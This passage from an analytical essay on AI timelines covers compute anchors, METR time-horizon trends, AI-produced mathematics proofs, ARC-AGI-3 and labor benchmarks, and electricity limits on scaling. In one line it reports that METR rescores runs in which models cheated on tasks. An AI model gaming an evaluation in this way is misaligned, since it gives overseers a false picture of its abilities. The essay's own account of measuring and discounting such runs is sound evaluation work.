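Neither figure is a forecast. Even over the 12 years, spending on the largest run would have to rise nearly a million-fold if chips keep improving by 49% a year, and the world economy couldn't pay for that. But people who follow these trends find "centuries" implausible because, at recent rates of growth, even a computing requirement as large as that of all of evolution would be met within decades.

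The upper bound may also be too low. Human intelligence may have evolved by a rare coincidence, in which case repeating the same amount of computation would probably fail. The figure of 10⁴¹ also covers only the animals' nervous systems. Engineers who wanted to rerun evolution would have to simulate bodies, food and predators too, which might take much more computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the dangers of superintelligence, objected to the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that there is no reason to expect AI to arrive when computing power reaches any biological figure. He expected it to arrive before the report's dates.

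Later evidence has moved the estimates earlier, mainly because the inputs grew faster than Cotra assumed. She expected algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, while the later estimate is every eight months. At her rate, the 12 years in the example become 18. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which used the same method but also let AI speed up AI research, gave 2040. AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A similar model from Epoch AI gives 2034.

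The lifetime anchor has been less accurate. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up, but did not produce human-level AI. Machines trained by current methods evidently learn less from each operation than a child does, as LeCun's example of the teenage driver also suggests.

AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a "surprisingly good track record". Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, but he later moved the date to 2040. His first date was wrong, so the record is good only compared with what others were saying at the time. The group's own model now extrapolates measured AI ability instead of setting the requirement by comparison with the brain. The measure the group trusts most is METR's time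 horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

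Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools and a limit on how much it may write. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated and score them again. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance p that the model completes a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 8 hours and k = 0.9 would complete 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 1.7 hours.

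GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The people who set the times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

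### The trend up to late 2026

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, found that the new data showed faster growth than before. Their estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

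In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
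|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. In March, after the jump from five hours to twelve, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

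Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so a model that enters this range should pass through it quickly. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the nearly constant difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't explain the rapid growth since then.

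The level of the time horizons is much less certain than their trend. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when people who had tried a task and failed were taken into account. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

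Such errors matter far less to a forecast than the doubling time does. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves any later date by just over four months at the current rate. The horizon has to double 5.6 times to get from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes 20 months at the current rate and 40 months at the old one. It has to double 11 times to reach a 40-year career, which takes about three years at the current rate or six and a half at the old one. Reaching a career-length horizon would take two centuries only if each doubling took 18 years.

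### Real work and METR's tasks

A horizon of a working year on METR's tasks would not mean that AI can do every job that takes a year. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic check scored it. METR also found that horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

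A plausible reason for the difference is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Newsroom America explains that this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, such as designing new tests of AI. None of the models' attempts at this was useful, but the newer models still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

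*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the same models' horizons on work inside AI companies. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do the work their own staff give them. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam gets an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

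A constant 33-fold gap would not delay superintelligence by much. It equals five doublings, so AI would be able to do real work about 18 months after it could do test tasks of the same length at the newer rate of progress, or three years after at the old rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If AI's performance on real work improves at a slower exponential rate, or not exponentially at all, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do that work.

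Four months is a short record, though, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Naam considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% are, and the model with the 8-hour horizon from the earlier example attempts them all. To succeed on 80% of them, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which lowers its 80% horizon from 1.7 hours to 22 minutes. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of a large gap, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why the gap is growing.

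Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. In the set that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks took a person more than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and the rest were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six tasks in the earlier set took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at much else.

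Cotra doesn't take the exact horizons literally for this reason, but she thinks the results on individual tasks are hard to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon, attempted 19 software tasks that took people more than eight hours. It completed 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. Both had unusually precise specifications, so they show what AI can do when somebody has already decided exactly what to build.

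### How long a horizon would be enough

Nobody knows what horizon would count as superhuman. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years. By April he had reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the revision brings the milestone forward by only about six months. But the revision was a matter of judgment, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

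One argument for an early date is that growth has to become faster than exponential. If AI ever does better than people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, and no ordinary exponential curve gets there. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each takes 5% less time, the total is 72 months. The reasoning is sound if AI eventually surpasses people at tasks of every length, but it can't be used to predict when the acceleration will start. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the record much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. Lifland's group admits that people strongly disagree about how far growth will exceed an exponential, and that the forecast depends enormously on the answer.

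Cotra suggests another reason why a modest horizon might be enough. Several people can hardly share an hour of debugging, but a team can easily divide a month-long project, and hardly any software project requires a year of work that can't be divided. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the work while others do the pieces, and together they might complete projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that don't require such understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a large team.

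Her one possible example of a task that really takes a year is a mathematician's long struggle with a hard conjecture. Scientific research may contain many such tasks, and they are the ones people would most want a superintelligence to do. A long time horizon on software tasks is weaker evidence of ability on these research tasks, especially when nobody can check each step automatically.

Even forecasters who rely on these trends allow for a long wait. In late 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. By April 2026, his median was mid-2030. In August, he and his colleagues said they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which avoids choosing a horizon. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI that could replace the best human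 AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

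## Whether recent results have closed the supposed gaps

If AI lacks some essential idea, larger computers and more training of the same kind should fail to produce the abilities that depend on it. Many sceptics named those abilities in advance, so people can now compare the predictions with what AI systems do. An AI system's success doesn't always refute a prediction, because developers may have found the missing idea in the meantime, or trained the system to pass one test without giving it the general ability.

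### Original mathematics

Deutsch and Larson thought present methods couldn't produce new ideas. Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because able people have already tried the methods they know. In January 2026, AI wasn't close to solving any of them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what AI could do. As late as August, The Decoder reported that the hardest problems "remain out of reach".

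On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The proof shows that it can when a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The force sets up a vortex, which stretches and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the equations break down after a finite time.

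The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI did it. A week earlier, the company had set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

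In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. The average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, at least 6,000 times fewer than Navier–Stokes took.

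One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast methods can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. For example, suppose you want to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof uses a completely new construction.

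The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, which depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros still in question lie in a strip one unit wide, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Another of the October papers rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. The usual estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, that would lower the bound from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

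On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs had then accepted the proof.

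Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Computer scientists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, both have about 2 × 10¹⁸ terms for a 20 × 20 table, but a shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any power of the table's size.

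These successes are part of a broader trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. Counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

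### What people contributed

People helped much more with some of these results than with others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt each. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported in November. So the less famous October results are stronger evidence than the Riemann proof that AI can be original without help. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

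The history of the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from both companies. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

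Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It left out one result because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The Riemann proof might fail this test too.

In September and October, people also chose the problems, and Roitblat and Deutsch consider choosing problems an essential part of general intelligence. There was a small exception in August. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it found a different result about the zeta function, offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

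### Whether the ideas were new

In March, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, explained why his colleagues prized the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes his view that a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When Claude produced its August result, about three months before the full proof, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

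Tao was saying that the problem, rather than AI, needed new mathematics or a new connection. If he was right, a system built by present methods helped to supply it. Experts have said similar things about other results. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem Claude made progress on in August had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

Other results look more like skilful recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer remarks that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. He recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians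 get credit for this kind of work, so it would be odd to demand more of a machine.

It isn't yet clear how new the ideas in the Riemann proof are, because nobody fully understands it. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, still a working draft, that relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. A shorter Lean version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days of the original. Deutsch could still fairly object that he asked for explanations, and this proof doesn't come with one. Bessis (2026) had made a similar point in April in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

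The prediction that present methods can't do original mathematics has failed. The narrower claim, that they can't produce deep explanations, is still open.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Sceptics also argued that AI couldn't quickly learn new rules. The ARC Prize Foundation designed a test of this ability and predicted in its report *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that success would require "new AI capabilities", such as exploration, planning and memory.

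The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player makes one move at a time, by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the moves do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rejected games that resembled existing ones. They also ran programs that moved at random for a million steps, to make sure no level after the first could be won by luck.

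An AI system's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. People could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored under 1% in March. That month, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC tests, concluded that even systems good at fixed puzzles lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence.

Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its position. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in two posts that month.

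All these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also tried a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on it. With medium reasoning effort, its score rose from 38.6% on the standard setup to 98.4% on this one. It therefore did worse on the standard setup mostly because it lacked a good record of its own reasoning, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

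The weakness of this evidence is that AI companies may have trained their models for the test. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' standard numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. A company could also generate thousands of new games and train a model by rewarding it for winning them. The official games would still be new to the model, but the kind of game would be familiar. People have usually played games before too, but far fewer of them.

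In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds symbolic models of the game world, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He said the key question of how robust this ability is remained unanswered, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet on ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had yet done any of them.

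Marcus and other sceptics have a point that new ideas were needed. The ARC Prize Foundation found that models trained only to predict text, without reasoning step by step before they answer, still did poorly in March on its first test, from 2019. Making such models larger wasn't enough. Reasoning models were a change of method, and OpenAI demonstrated them on that test in 2024, so the field found what was missing within about five years.

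### Continual learning and dexterity

The ARC results show that a model can learn a new game and use what it learned a few minutes later. But when people say AI can't learn continually, they usually mean that it can't get better at a job over six months, and the results don't show that it can.

Some systems in the ARC contests do change their weights during the test. They use test-time training, which adjusts a network on a new puzzle's examples before it answers. In 2025, a team from Nvidia used this method with a fairly small network to win the contest on the second ARC test with a score of 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% for 2026. So a network can adapt its weights to a handful of examples, but the contest doesn't measure whether it keeps its old skills while adding new ones for months. Notes and stored reasoning may turn out to be a good enough substitute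 for that kind of learning. A person whose only memory was a perfect diary could do many jobs, but would probably be slow at those that depend on practice.

This year's results have done least to close the gap in dexterity. None of them bears on Brooks's argument about touch, since ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based so that reflexes don't matter, and writing a proof doesn't require manual skill. The methods behind the successes are also harder to use with robots. Ten thousand copies of a model can do about 100 years of work in 88 hours, but to practise a manual skill on that scale, developers would need 10,000 robots or a simulator that models touch accurately.

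### Paid work

Marcus's doubts about open-ended tasks are easiest to test on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

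This is strong evidence against the idea that AI has advanced only in mathematics and games, because freelance projects rarely come with a program that can score the result. Still, the best system fell short of the professional on 59% of projects. Freelance projects also tend to cover only the parts of a job that someone can describe in writing and give to a stranger.

Hong's November test at Epoch AI used less tidy tasks, drawn from the work of the organisation's own staff, and no model met the standard for employees. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude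 models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

The last two faults matter most for originality, because a researcher who can't tell which finding is important or when a colleague's draft is better won't improve much by working longer.

### Easy questions and research judgment

AI systems also still make mistakes that people don't. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, each of which at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

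The fall in scores when the test is repeated suggests that models sometimes fail on many questions that they usually get right. If all the errors came from a few questions that a model could never answer, repeating the test would hardly lower its score. By comparison, a person with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get a question right five times in a row 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

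Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits LeCun's complaint that AI learns too little about the physical world, though it is hard to say that a system scoring 97% on a single try lacks the ability. Unreliability matters most in long tasks where nobody notices a mistake until the end.

Research judgment is a more serious weakness. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%. In November, Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

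The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, and even the 60% score could be luck. The experts' labels may also be wrong, since nobody knows how most of the proposals would have turned out. But the newer models are much better at mathematics than those from the summer, and the test shows no sign that their judgment of research also improved.

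### Tasks that somebody can check

There are two main ways to read this evidence. The first is that the gaps were never fundamental, that AI was bad at these tasks because models were too small or had too little training, and that larger models and more training will fix the remaining weaknesses too. The second is that AI has become very good at tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and its success there is weak evidence of how well it will do on other tasks.

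A check helps with both training and use. In training, it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In use, it turns a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

A proof checker then picks out the right one. Without it, somebody has to choose, and a random choice is right only about 5% of the time.

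Errors in judgment compound when a model has to choose among many research proposals. Suppose exactly one of 128 proposals is good, and the model chooses by knockout, comparing two at a time. The good proposal has to win seven comparisons. If the model picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, as in TASTE, the good one wins with probability 0.6⁷, or 3%. That probability rises to 16% at the human rate of 77%, and to 100% with a reliable checker.

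The tests with a record of improvement don't all favour the same reading:

| Test | How scoring works | Earlier best | Newest models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | The game detects a win | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| TASTE | Agreement with experts | 60% (August 2026) | About 50% or lower |

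The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for the first reading, because the score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year even though most freelance work can't be checked automatically. TASTE is the clearest evidence for the second, although it is small. The ARC Prize Foundation took the second view in March, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Williams also takes the possibility seriously, and imagines AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

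The October proofs don't fit either reading neatly. Only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, yet by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Specialists may find more errors, but the model evidently got most of its arguments right without a certificate for each one. It may have learned to check its own reasoning while training on problems with known answers. If that skill carries over to fields without proofs, the second reading is wrong.

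Four observations would help to separate the two:

- **Explaining the Riemann proof.** Mathematicians will spend months looking for the ideas in it. If a model can write an account that lets them use those ideas elsewhere, AI can produce understanding as well as certificates.
- **Judging research by its results.** A larger version of TASTE could use proposals that people later carried out, and score the models on which ones worked. If newer models keep improving at mathematics but not at this, the second reading gains a lot.
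- **Six months in one job.** An employer could compare an AI agent that has done a job for six months with a fresh copy that has the same written notes. If the experienced agent isn't better, continual learning is still missing.
- **Work that only people can grade.** Scores on tests like Epoch AI's should keep rising on the first reading. On the second, they should level off while scores on checkable tasks go on climbing.

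Even if the second reading is right, that alone wouldn't mean superintelligence is centuries away. Researchers would still have one large problem to solve, which is how to train AI on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Someone who expects a wait of centuries has to believe that this problem is far harder than the ones researchers have solved since 2019, or that several others would remain after it.

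## What happens to the date if growth in computing power stops

A wait of centuries is possible even if present methods lack nothing. Suppose AI improves whenever developers use more compute, but superintelligence needs a million times more than today's largest training runs use. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(1,000,000) / ln g = 13.8 / ln g

If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, a millionfold increase takes about 9 years. At 1.3-fold a year, it takes about 53 years. Developers would get roughly that slower rate if their electricity supply stopped growing but chips kept improving, because the operations AI chips do per unit of energy rose 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. If chips stopped improving too, and AI took a fixed share of the world's output,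 computing power would grow only as fast as the economy. At 3.5% a year, a millionfold increase would take about 400 years.

### Soon or much later

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks it could be anything from today's amount to 10¹² times as much, and that each of the twelve tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it covers about two thirds of a step each year, which adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that superintelligence has arrived. That chance reaches 22% by the end of 2030.

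If growth then falls to 1.3-fold a year, each further year adds only 0.9 percentage points, and her median is about 2060. If it falls to 3.5% a year, each further year adds 0.12 points, and her median is about 2257. She can therefore think superintelligence is fairly likely within four years and still expect to wait centuries if it doesn't arrive by then.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future of AI training, makes a milder version of this argument. It estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training compute will take until about 2050, because funding can't sustain the current pace past about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. If the models of around 2030 fall short, the wait could last decades, according to the essay. For the wait to last centuries, growth in compute would have to fall much further, to about the growth rate of the whole economy.

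### Electricity

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030:

| Limit | What a developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
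| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | Current chips and networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays matter because the layers of a neural network have to work one after another, which limits how many training steps fit into a few months. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times the compute of Grok 4, would likely be possible by 2030. A run a million times larger than Grok 4's would take 5 × 10³² operations, which is above every range in the table.

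Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit developers reach. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips that each needed 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or 6 gigawatts.

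Two of the three savings will soon run out. Developers can't keep halving the precision of their arithmetic, and they are unlikely to train one model for much more than a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, while training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year. If runs had stayed the same length, compute would have grown only 3.4-fold a year.

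If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year after 2030 and chips became 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power needed for the largest run would grow 3.5-fold a year. Starting from 6 gigawatts, it would equal the average output of all US power stations in 2023 after three and a half years. After five years it would equal the world's electricity use in 2025, which IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. So growth at the recent rate almost certainly has to end by the mid-2030s.

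Slower growth can last much longer, but it has a limit too. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, and the physical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, chips of this general kind can become at most about 240,000 times more efficient. With a fixed supply of electricity, efficiency gains alone would not be enough for the millionfold increase.

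The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, already expects slower growth. Its November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, twice the current level (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, adds that the expansion is straining grids and disrupting the supply of equipment. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030, which is 1.25-fold growth a year. If chips improve at their historical rate, total AI compute would grow only about 1.6-fold a year, and a millionfold increase would take about 30 years.

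### Chips, data and money

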